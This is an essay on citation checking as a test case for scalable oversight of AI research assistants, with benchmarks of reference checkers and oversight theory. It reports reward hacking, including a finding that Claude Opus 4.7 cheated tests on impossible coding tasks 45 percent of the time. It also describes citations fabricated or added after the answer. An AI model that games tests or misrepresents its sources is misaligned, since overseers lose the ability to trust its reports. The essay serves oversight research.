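# Citation checking as a test case for scalable oversight of AI research assistants

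## What it means to oversee a research assistant and to check a citation

An AI research assistant is a system that takes a question, searches for documents, reads them and writes an answer or a report with references. Companies sell assistants that search in many steps as "deep research agents". OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes models that draw on hundreds of sources for legal, scientific or market research and may take tens of minutes per request. The user then has to decide how much of the report to believe, usually in far less time than it would take to do the research by hand, and often without the necessary training.

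AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably judge the output unaided. Citations are a natural place to study this problem because even people who could not judge an argument can look up the references it cites.

### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version of the problem, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. Asking the people in the office whether they had lost an item would correctly settle any doubtful case, but they won't tolerate being asked all day. The robot therefore has to learn good behaviour from only a few of these checks.

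Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focus on systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". More time does not help a supervisor who lacks the relevant knowledge. They give the example of people with no medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a language model, without access to clinicians or medical literature. The model has memorised more medical research than any one doctor, but much of it is outdated or debunked. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this problem a "dependency trap", because people most want AI where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but they need that same judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there.

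Research reports can be hard to oversee because checking them takes too long or because they are too difficult for the checker to understand, but time is probably the first obstacle. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They are writing about code and experiments in AI laboratories, but reports raise much the same problem. Bowman and colleagues put the reading time of a 5,000-word short story at 15 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a checker would need 15 to 30 hours to read sixty cited documents of that length in full, for a report that the assistant finished in under an hour. The checker can often save time by going straight to the relevant page, but scientific papers take longer to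 read than short stories.

Most proposed remedies give the supervisor help from AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several. In debate, models argue against each other before a weaker judge. Recursive reward modelling splits a hard evaluation into easier ones that people can supervise. Process supervision scores the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. Citation checking is simpler than any of these. The overseer takes the claims that cite outside evidence and looks at that evidence.

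### How an assistant produces a cited report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the process to the three actions of search, fetch and stop. A search returns a short list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. A fetch returns the content of one page. The model reads what comes back, chooses its next query or page, and continues until it has gathered the evidence from which it writes the report. OpenAI's version can also search within a page, and it outputs a list of these actions along with the report. Each citation in the report is a record with a web address, a title and two numbers that mark its position in the text. The record identifies the cited page but not the passage, so whoever checks the citation has to find the passage again.

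Larger systems divide the work among several agents. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an orchestrator assigns search tasks, reader agents return snippets with citations, an aggregator merges the snippets into short reports, and a writer composes the final text. Two steps therefore separate the writer from the pages it cites. Anthropic's Research feature uses a separate sub-agent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

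All these designs rely on retrieval grounding, known technically as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the developer gives the model retrieved documents and has it answer from them instead of from what it absorbed in training. The aim is for every claim to come from a document that the reader can open. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance", meaning that a reader who follows it will find where the sentence came from.

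Grounding alone does not guarantee that a sentence agrees with the page it cites. It makes invented sources less likely, because the system has real pages to cite, but the model can still misread a page, blend two of them, or write from memory and cite whatever looks closest. Much depends on when the system adds the citation. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) separates systems that write the answer and citations in one pass from systems that draft first and add citations later. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a citation added later cannot reflect how the system produced the answer, because the answer already existed. A citation written in the same pass may or may not reflect it.

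### Six levels of checking

Checking a citation can mean anything from clicking a link to repeating a clinical trial. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) ranks three checks by difficulty: whether the link works, whether the page is on the topic, and whether it supports the claim. The table adds three more. Its costs are rough orders of magnitude for a single citation.

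| Level | Question | Who or what can check | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Does the address or identifier open? | A program | A second or so of computing |
| Existence | Do title, authors, venue and year match a real work? | A program with a bibliographic database; a person for doubtful cases | Seconds, or a few minutes by hand |
| Topic | Is the source about the same subject? | A language model, or anyone who reads the abstract | About a cent, or a minute by hand |
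| Support | Does the source back the claim? | A language model with the full text; a careful reader, sometimes a specialist | A few cents, or minutes to half an hour by hand |
| Source use | Did the system rely on the source? | Someone who can rerun the system on altered documents | Several runs, plus access that outsiders rarely have |
| Truth | Is the source itself right? | Specialists, other studies, sometimes a new experiment | Hours to years |

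Suppose an assistant writes, "Weekly phone calls from a nurse cut hospital readmissions among heart-failure patients by 30 percent." It cites Marlow and Teng, "Telephone Follow-Up After Discharge", a 2019 article in a nursing journal, and gives a link. (The sentence, the authors and the article are all invented.)

**Link.** A program requests the address. Onweller and colleagues score the link 1 if content comes back and 0 if the server reports an error, refuses access or takes too long. Either score is only weak evidence about the citation. Publishers move articles, charge for them and block automated visitors, so a link to a real source can score 0. A link can also score 1 because it opens a real article on soil drainage, even though the cited article by Marlow and Teng doesn't exist and the reference is fabricated.

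**Existence.** A checker, meaning any tool that gives a verdict on a citation, looks up the work in a bibliographic database and compares the details. This is mechanical but not trivial, because a preprint and its journal version may have different years or even different titles, and databases have gaps. The designer must choose how much mismatch to allow. Allowing more reduces the share of good references the checker wrongly flags, but also the share of bad ones it catches. Even if Marlow and Teng are real and every detail matches, their article might be about patients who went home after hip surgery and contain nothing about heart failure.

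**Topic.** Onweller and colleagues use a language-model judge for this check, meaning a language model that gives the verdict in place of a human evaluator. The judge receives the claim and the first 5,000 characters of the page, and decides whether they concern the same subject. A citation can pass this check and still be unsupported, which means that the source is real but does not back the claim. For example, Marlow and Teng may have studied nurse calls to heart-failure patients but found that readmissions fell by 13 percent, that emergency visits fell with no change in readmissions, or that readmissions fell by 30 percent only among patients over eighty.

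To check support, a human or machine judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with those in the source. Onweller and colleagues' judge gives a zero when the source contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves it uncertain. They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. Other researchers use natural language inference classifiers, models trained to decide whether one text implies another.

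A checker has to settle what the claim is before comparing it with the source. Onweller and colleagues' software splits a report into sentences and applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This works when a writer uses one reference for a whole paragraph, but it unfairly fails a citation that the writer meant only for the last sentence. Wallat and colleagues show a citation attached to the single word "tallest", which nobody can check without restoring the full claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Some of the remaining work is judgement. If Marlow and Teng ran their trial in two hospitals, careful readers could disagree about whether it supports a sentence about heart-failure patients in general.

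Even if it does, and the article gives the 30 percent figure, the assistant could have taken the number from a hospital's press release or from memory, then looked for a respectable article with the same figure.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They call answering first and finding a source second "post-rationalization". For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. A model that got the answer from the document would produce the same output, so a reader cannot tell from the report which of the two happened.

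Logs help a little. If the assistant never opened the article, it cannot have relied on the full text, though it may have used the snippet in the search results. To learn more, an investigator has to interfere with the documents and watch what changes. Khan and Bhuyan adapt a test from Wallat and colleagues. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage per sentence. The researchers copy four words from one of its sentences into a retrieved passage that the model did not cite for it, run the model again with the same instructions, and see whether the citation moves to the doctored passage. Since editing the documents could shift citations for other reasons, they subtract a control:

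effect of the planted words = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

If the citation moves, it was based on surface wording, but if it stays, the result is harder to interpret, because a model can write from memory and then pick the right passage. Computing is cheap for small models, and Khan and Bhuyan used free cloud hardware. The obstacle is that the test requires control over which passages the model sees, which users of commercial assistants seldom have.

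Someone who only wants to know whether nurse calls work may not care where the assistant got its figure, as long as the cited article supports it. An overseer has more reason to care. If the assistant writes from memory and looks for sources afterwards, one good citation is poor evidence that the next sentence is right, because the assistant may misremember a fact and still find a loosely similar source to cite.

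**Truth.** Even if the assistant opened the article, found the 30 percent figure and copied it faithfully, the figure may be wrong. Marlow and Teng may have miscounted, the journal may have retracted the paper, or larger trials may have found no effect. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can have a correct citation when the cited document is false. A program can look for a retraction notice, but somebody has to judge the trial itself. The overseer then has the same difficulty judging Marlow and Teng's work as they originally had judging the assistant's.

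The levels are ordered by difficulty, but a citation can fail an easy one and pass a harder one. For example, a dead link may belong to a real article that fully supports the claim. All six levels start from the sentences the assistant wrote, so they can miss what it left out. Willison (2025), a software developer who tried OpenAI's tool, thought that checking references would catch most invented claims but that "misinformation by omission" was much harder to spot. If the search never turned up the larger trials, the sentence about nurse calls could have a flawless citation and still mislead.

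### Checks as training signals

A check that a machine can run cheaply can also serve to train the system under check. Two terms from machine learning matter here.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure is meant to assess. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from bugs in the environment that the system exploits, but describes the line between them as fuzzy.

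In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rather than a person decides whether an answer earns reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, gives a fixed reward for an answer verified as correct and none otherwise, then subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The method needs a task with a checkable outcome, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer.

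The reward depends only on what the program checks. Khan and Bhuyan describe search agents whose developers reward them for a correct final answer, whether or not they cited the passage they used. A developer who wanted to reward good citations could use an ordinary program to check the links and confirm that the cited sources exist. Checking whether a source supports the claim would usually require a learned judge, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model in training can find the flaws in a learned scorer more easily than in a fixed computation.

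## The argument for using citations as a test case

Researchers who study scalable oversight need tasks on which they can tell whether the oversight worked. The argument that citations are such a task has five premises:

1. Checking a citation costs less than producing the claim it supports.
2. Someone can establish the right verdict without relying on the model.
3. Capable models really do get citations wrong.
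4. Researchers can try general oversight methods on citations, including decomposition, critique, AI-assisted checking, random inspection and debate.
5. What they learn carries over to claims that are harder to check.

If only the first four hold, citations are convenient to study but the results are about citations and nothing else.

### Cost and the answer key

An assistant may go through dozens of articles to write one sentence, while the checker opens only the article it cites. Checking therefore takes a person less time than doing the research by hand, though the assistant itself needs only minutes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers lose much of this saving because they spend their time tracing which passage supports which sentence. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that verifying one claim can take hours and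 that a report may contain hundreds of claims.

But those hours are for checking a claim against the wider scientific literature. Comparing it with one cited article takes much less work, and developers could make the relevant passage easier to find by having assistants quote it. So the first premise holds for checking whether a source exists and usually for checking whether it supports the claim, but not for checking whether the claim is true. Citation checks also cover only part of a report. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, sorts claims into six types and checks three of them against outside evidence: claims with their own citation and two types of uncited claim whose support appears elsewhere in the report. The other three are structural, internal or otherwise impossible to verify from outside.

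The correct verdict on whether a source supports a claim has to come from readers, and expert readers are less reliable than one might hope. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims from AI-written reports. The specialists had proposed the reports' questions themselves, in fields where they had published. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got 60.8 percent of these right. Four in five of the hidden tests contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed roughly a quarter of the errors even if they wrongly rejected every sound claim.

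This is a serious problem for anyone who wants experts to supply the answer key. But the specialists were judging whether claims were true, which is harder than judging whether a source supports them, and they did better when they reviewed disputes. When an AI agent disagreed with a recorded verdict, it submitted evidence and the specialist decided whether to change the record. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9 percent. The answer key loses some independence this way, because any mistake that agents and experts share will stay in it. Researchers can avoid this by planting the errors themselves, as Huang and colleagues did for the hidden tests. Someone who changes a number in a correct sentence already knows the right verdict, although planted errors may not resemble the ones assistants make unprompted.

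### Model failures and general methods

Looking up every reference should prevent most fabricated citations, but not misreadings of real papers. This matters because citation failures would teach little about oversight if better engineering could eliminate them. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) asked models to summarise the abstracts of eight papers and found summaries that exaggerated results or presented a study's purpose as its outcome. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date and so are their error rates, but no database lookup would catch such mistakes.

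The reason a model fails also matters. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few good examples, makes it perform well. If it is capable in this sense but does badly by default, they call it misaligned. An assistant that writes a false sentence about an abstract, then spots the error when someone asks it to compare the two, is a better subject for oversight research than one that cannot read a scanned table.

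General oversight methods are fairly easy to apply to citations. Decomposition splits a report into claim-source pairs. In critique, a model describes any problems with each pair. In debate, one model could argue that the source supports the claim and another that it does not, with both quoting passages to a judge who has not read the source.

Checking citations may be too easy to require scalable oversight. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) asks for "fuzzy tasks", where no simple programmed training signal is good enough. Go doesn't qualify because a program can determine who won. Checking whether a cited source exists doesn't qualify for the same reason, but checking whether the source supports the claim is a better fit because it can require judgement.

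An overseer can also count bad citations without having to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated safety research can mislead through undetected errors in individual results or through flawed ways of combining them, and that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine evidence with correlated errors. For example, ten papers that each suggest a system is safe may all rest on one wrong assumption. Researchers could instead ask whether all the cited evidence together supports a report's conclusion, but they would then lose much of the answer key that citation checking provides.

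### What "carrying over" means

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* separates a "true task" from a "training proxy", a related task that is easier to train on. Here the proxy is accurate citation. The true task is making sound claims that the overseer has no affordable and reliable way to verify, for example that an idea is new or a finding important. The paper's three conditions for training on a proxy to work then become:

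- Assistants that cite more accurately also make fewer errors in their uncheckable claims.
- This link survives the move from training to deployment.
- The assistant's performance survives the same move.

A separate claim is that oversight methods which catch more bad citations also catch more bad judgements of novelty or importance. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, debate might help a judge assess both citations and judgements of novelty or importance, even if a model trained on citation checks learns only how to cite.

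Testing this is difficult because nobody can directly score the uncheckable claims, so researchers need stand-ins, such as questions that experts can settle but the overseers cannot, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training ended. It is uncertain whether methods transfer even between more similar tasks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that methods for checking the short answers in BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, do not transfer to long reports with many claims. Experiments are relevant to the fifth premise, but the argument for the other four does not settle it.

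### Sandwiching

Cotra also proposed the experimental design that citation checking would have to fit. In "sandwiching", researchers pick a task on which a model is better than one group of people, the non-experts, and worse than another, the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything they have written. The experts then grade the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model better than any human, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

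Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. In one task, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that the model had in full. Some of them came up with a form of citation checking on their own, asking the model for a quotation containing the answer and looking for it in the story. People using the model did better than people or the model alone, though *Confirmation bias* warns that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in this kind of work. The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not have.

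In a sandwiching experiment on citations, the non-experts could be readers without training in the field, or trained readers with too little time. The model would have the full articles, and specialists or planted errors would provide the answers. Non-experts can check on their own whether a cited paper exists, and even specialists struggle to judge whether a claim is true, so neither task suits the experiment well. Checking whether the paper supports the claim falls between the two in difficulty. George and Stuhlmüller reported only 38 percent agreement among non-expert contractors on which claims were unsupported, which leaves plenty of room for a method to help.

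### Rival test cases

Other tasks offer an answer key too, and some of the keys are better.

| Test case | Realism | Cost of checking | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | High: users already rely on them | Low for existence, moderate for support | Databases for existence; readers or planted errors for support |
| Code with tests | High for programming | Very low once the tests exist | Exact for what the tests cover |
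| Formal proofs | Low for most research | Very low once the proof exists | Nearly perfect for the formal statement |
| Reading comprehension with a hidden passage | Moderate: the overseer's ignorance is artificial | Low, since datasets exist | Good: people who read the whole text can settle most questions |

Code is the strongest alternative to citations as a test case. Writing code is useful work, and a computer can run the tests thousands of times. But the tests may miss bugs, and models sometimes try to pass them without doing the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default. Code is therefore good for studying reward hacking, but it gives little practice in judging prose.

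A small program checks each step of a formal proof, so the only remaining doubt is whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Writing such proofs used to take people years. Anthropic has released a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote, largely autonomously, in 11 days. But hardly any claim in a medical or policy report has a formal statement to prove.

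Hiding a passage lets researchers control exactly what the overseer can see. Published estimates put human accuracy on Bowman and colleagues' story questions at 93.5 percent without the short time limit. But the overseer in this setup lacks knowledge only because the researchers withheld the text. An overseer checking a research report has a real gap in knowledge, which is probably the best reason to use citations as a test case despite the messier answer key.

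### From process supervision to factored verification

The idea of overseeing a research assistant through small checks predates today's deep research agents. Ought, a machine-learning lab, built a research assistant called Elicit. *The plan for Elicit* describes its approach as training language models "by supervising reasoning processes, not outcomes". Stuhlmüller, in *My notes for managees at Ought*, presents Elicit as a bet that developers can break down a task, such as answering a science question from the literature, into steps people understand.

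*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) gives reasons for supervising how a system works instead of the results it produces. An outcome-based system improves by trying things and seeing what scores well. For long-term forecasts or policy decisions, the outcome may come too late or never, and a capable enough system will learn to game any substitute measure. People can trust a process-based system because each step makes sense. Ought's example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. They clarify the question, search for studies, and check whether each one had participants similar to them, was a randomised trial and has an acceptable risk of bias. They then discard the studies that fail these checks and summarise the rest.

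Ought acknowledged a weakness in this plan. End-to-end training can nearly always raise a chosen score further, but it can also make the separate steps lose their meaning. In vision and language, systems trained on outcomes had already outperformed more structured ones. Citation checking falls between the two approaches. It checks the support for each claim without waiting to see whether the conclusion proves right, but it examines the finished text rather than the reasoning that produced it.

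George and Stuhlmüller, working at Elicit, turned decomposition into a checker. A language model splits a summary into claims, then estimates for each claim the probability that the source supports it. The method multiplies the results:

P(summary is correct) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

If each of twenty claims has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the whole summary has only a 36 percent chance of being free of errors. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is an acknowledged simplification. The method, which checks each claim separately, was tested on HaluEval, where each document comes with one faithful summary and one containing a subtle invention. With GPT-4 it scored 76.2 percent, hardly better than the 75.5 percent from asking the model to reason about the summary as a whole. The weaker ChatGPT improved more, from 61.2 to 71.2 percent. It scored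 only 63.3 percent when it listed and checked all the claims in a single prompt, so the gain seems to come from checking them separately.

They then applied a cheaper version to 200 real Elicit queries, checking each cited sentence against the abstracts it cited. When they manually reviewed about a hundred verdicts, they agreed with all of GPT-4's "supported" verdicts but only 66 percent of its "unsupported" ones. After scaling down for these false alarms, they estimated 0.84 unsupported claims per GPT-4 summary. Giving GPT-4 the critiques and asking for a revision reduced this to 0.46. Simply asking it to find and fix its own errors had made the summaries worse.

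That looks like evidence that the model could do better than it did by default. However, the same method produced both the critiques and the count of remaining errors, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4 learning to pass that method's checks.

### Ten checks out of forty

Random inspection needs no AI at all. Suppose a report has 40 citations, 4 of them bad, and the overseer has time to check 10 at random. One bad citation escapes the sample with probability 30/40, the next then escapes with probability 29/39, and so on:

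P(at least one found) = 1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70

This assumes that the overseer recognises every bad citation they check. If they recognise only three in four, the chance drops to about 58 percent. Raising the original 70 percent chance to 95 percent would take 21 checks, more than half the report's citations.

A 70 percent chance of catching at least one bad citation may be enough to deter a careless supplier, but it does little to repair the report, because on average the overseer finds one bad citation and misses three. A clean sample is also weak reassurance, since it would still occur about one time in twenty if nine of the forty citations were bad.

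Suppose an AI helper flags ten citations, of which three are bad and seven are good. Its detection rate is 75 percent, its false-positive rate is 19 percent (7 in 36), and the precision of its flags is 30 percent. Despite the low precision, an overseer who checks all ten flagged citations finds three bad ones, whereas ten random checks would find one on average. The danger is that the helper misses the same errors as the assistant, for example because both run on the same model. The table compares three ways of using ten checks.

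| Checks | Helper flags 3 of the 4 bad citations | Helper flags 10 good citations and no bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | 1 found on average; 70% chance of at least one | 1 found on average; 70% chance |
| 10 flagged | 3 found | None found |
| 7 flagged, 3 at random from the rest | 2.2 found on average; 99% chance | 0.4 found on average; 36% chance |

The mixed plan gives up some of the benefit of a good helper in return for some protection against one that misses bad citations. Over many reports, the random checks would also show how much the helper misses. The helper's precision also depends on how often the assistant's citations are bad. If only one citation in forty were bad, a helper with the same error rates would flag about eight of the forty, and fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

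### Two theoretical papers

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, grades tasks by whether the available information settles the right output. He defines a reliability ceiling

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output, in bits, and I(X;Y) is how many of those bits the prompt removes. Say an answer involves 10 bits of uncertainty and the prompt removes 6. The ceiling is 0.6. If retrieved documents could remove 3 more, it would rise to 0.9, and the last bit would depend on taste or on other things that have no fixed value. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if the prompt settles everything, ideally verifiable if further context could, and unverifiable if something subjective always remains.

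The proof that no model can beat the ceiling is sound if the model learns about the missing context only through the prompt. That assumption fits facts poorly, because Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as part of this context, and models learn much of it in training. Dividing the gap into resolvable and subjective parts also requires that the prompt and context together fully determine the output.

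Most citation questions would be ideally verifiable, since the cited article supplies the missing context. This supports the premise that a right answer exists, but it does not show that the answer is easy to find, because "verifiable" in this paper has nothing to do with effort. Whether an idea is new may have a definite answer that nobody has the resources to establish. Majumdar also shows that a verifier that corrects errors during writing slows their accumulation, provided its corrections never make things worse. A citation checker that deletes good references would not meet that condition.

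*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) examines whether an overseer who sees only a model's text can tell an honest answer from a plausible invention. The paper defines a model as honest if it answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε when a question has an answer and abstains with at least that probability when it has none. In the paper's example, a model asked what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. A model that sees only the question must behave the same way in both cases, so it can't be honest in both if ε is below one half, because its probabilities of answering correctly and abstaining would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1.

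The algebra is correct, but a real model has training data from the world it operates in, and those data, or retrieval, may show whether the study exists. Mason and Anand therefore turn to the overseer in their second theorem, which assumes that verifying the invented answer would exceed the overseer's budget in both worlds. The overseer then sees the same thing and gives the same reward in both, so the model cannot learn from the reward to answer in one and abstain in the other. Adding judges does not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

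The argument depends mostly on the assumption that checking takes too much effort, which is often false for citations. Mason and Anand give an obscure or non-existent citation as an example of something too hard to verify, yet in their own experiment a program checks whether cited sources exist. They also say their argument does not apply to systems that show what the model retrieved or have a later judge return to the original material.

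The experiment used 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and four small open models. Without checks, 75.8 percent of responses were right. Checking a random 30 percent of answers would have raised this to about 83 percent at best. Checking the 30 percent whose length looked most suspicious raised it to 87.6 percent, and choosing them by entropy, a measure of how undecided the model was about each next word, raised it to 90.2 percent. But the models wrote invented references with more certainty than real ones, so entropy made the real citations look more suspicious. Using lookups for the citation questions brought the total to 91.8 percent.

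For claims that take too much effort to check, the theorem's assumption does hold, but the conclusion that no learning algorithm can reach honesty is too strong. Identical rewards mean only that the model learns nothing useful from the reward on that particular answer. The model still gets rewards on questions the overseer can check, and the documents it retrieves may differ depending on whether the study exists. It could learn from the easily checked cases to abstain when its documents contain no such study, then do the same where nobody checks. Mason and Anand's proof does not rule out this kind of generalization, which the fifth premise requires.

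## Tests of tools that check whether a reference exists

Wholly invented works are easy to catch by looking them up in bibliographic databases. Most of the difficulty lies in not flagging real ones.

### From reference to verdict

A reference in a finished report is a single string of text, so the checker first has to split it into title, authors, venue, year and any identifier. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an open web tool on AtomGPT.org that uses a small language model for this, with fixed text patterns as a fallback. The model can split the same reference differently on different runs, which may change the verdict. Tools that read BibTeX, a file format that labels every field, can skip this step.

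Next the checker searches one or more databases. Crossref registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers of published articles. The preprint server arXiv can search its own holdings, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar index works from many publishers. None of them is complete. The AtomGPT tool uses only Semantic Scholar, takes the closest candidates and scores each from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × title similarity + 0.25 × author similarity + 0.15 × journal similarity

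It keeps the best score and labels the reference "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60.

Suppose that "Telephone Follow-Up After Discharge" is a real article, but the assistant credits it to two people who did not write it. The title and journal match perfectly and the authors don't match at all, so the score is 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, or "partial". If the tool fails to extract the authors, it uses the title score in their place, so the citation scores 100 and is marked "verified" even though its authors are wrong.

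Other checkers compare each field separately, so a matching title can't make up for wrong authors. The open-source program bibtex-updater searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and DBLP, a computer science bibliography. It picks the best candidate by title and authors, then reports which fields don't match. Checking each field separately makes it sensitive to harmless variation. It recognises alternative names for 17 major AI conferences, but journal abbreviations such as "ACM Trans. Graph." caused many false alarms.

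Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT tool on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. It labeled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Author names exposed most of the fakes, since many of the invented titles closely resembled real ones. But the test contained no real references, so a checker that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. Software from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, had also flagged all the fakes before a person confirmed them, so the test excludes any fabrications that the software missed.

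### The spread of results

A fair test needs good and bad references, and three rates:

- detection rate = bad references flagged / all bad references
- false-positive rate = good references flagged / all good references
- precision of flags = bad references flagged / all references flagged

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses 2,526 BibTeX entries to measure both. Of these, 1,036 are real references, nearly all to papers from five machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 contain 14 types of error, grouped into three tiers by how much work a person would need to find them. The easy tier includes DOIs that lead nowhere, dates in the future and authors called John Doe and Jane Smith. Finding errors in the middle tier requires comparing fields, for example to notice that a real paper is listed under the wrong conference. The hard tier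 includes slightly altered titles, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need", and wholly invented papers with realistic details.

Programs created most of the errors by altering real references, and only 108 came from documented cases. The main results cover 1,119 of the entries. Looking up the DOI alone detected 21.8 percent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of the good ones. It misses most bad references because they can have a working DOI or none at all. About half of the real references also had no DOI, so a missing DOI doesn't show that a reference is bad.

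Twelve language models judged the same entries from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 47.6 percent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5.0 percent of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 91.6 percent and wrongly flagged 16.1 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 91.1 percent but wrongly flagged 70.2 percent. Nearly all the models had the most trouble with slightly altered titles and with real titles under the wrong authors, because detecting these errors requires exact recall of a paper's details.

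Stronger models have since replaced most of these, and results for a model may change even when its name doesn't. Kim and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in May and again in September 2026 with the same prompt and entries. Its detection rate rose from 78.1 to 91.6 percent and its false-positive rate from 12.7 to 16.1 percent. Error rates also depend on the prompt's wording. On a sample of 150 entries, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58.0 to 21.2 percent, though the ranking of the models barely changed. Anyone relying on such a model needs to measure its error rates with their own prompt and repeat the measurement over time.

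### Gaps in the databases

Giving a model access to databases raises detection, but it can also raise the false-positive rate. With up to five searches per reference, GPT-5.1's detection rate rose from 83.7 to 96.7 percent, and its false-positive rate rose from 41.1 to 47.8 percent. When Kim and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 consult bibtex-updater, the model's false-positive rate rose from 12.7 percent in the May run to 43.1 percent.

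The researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, even though a real paper is often missing from one database and present in another. To isolate the effect, they replaced the language model with a program that searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title and applied three different rules to the same results.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
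|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The last rule removes most false alarms but catches few errors, because an altered reference often keeps its real title. A better rule flags a reference if no database has it, or if a database has it with contradictory details. The tool bibtex-updater uses this rule and detected 82.0 percent of errors, with a false-positive rate of 5.1 percent.

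A checker also has to distinguish a search that finds no matching paper from a search that fails. In one comparison, 53.7 percent of entries had at least one search that never completed. With proper access keys and slower requests, this fell to 10.0 percent. A program that treats failed searches as evidence of fabrication will flag more references as fabricated when a server is busy.

False alarms affect some authors more than others. Across 18 checkers, the average false-positive rate was 44 percent for papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and 9 percent for papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference. None of the real ICML references in the test had a DOI, while all the real CVPR references did.

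### Papers newer than the model

Models that judge from memory have a similar problem with recent work. Kim and colleagues made a separate set with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated unfamiliar papers as suspicious, so their false-positive rates were higher on this set than on the older papers. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1 to 75.9 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 10.0 to 59.5 percent.

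Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 12 and 7 percent. They may have recognised more of the papers because their training data run later, though a check of whether Opus could recall them suggested better judgement in its case. Both wrongly flagged about 95 percent of real biomedical references dated 2026, and the other nine models tested flagged 99 percent or more. In 89 percent of these false alarms, the stated reason was the date, for example that 2026 was in the future.

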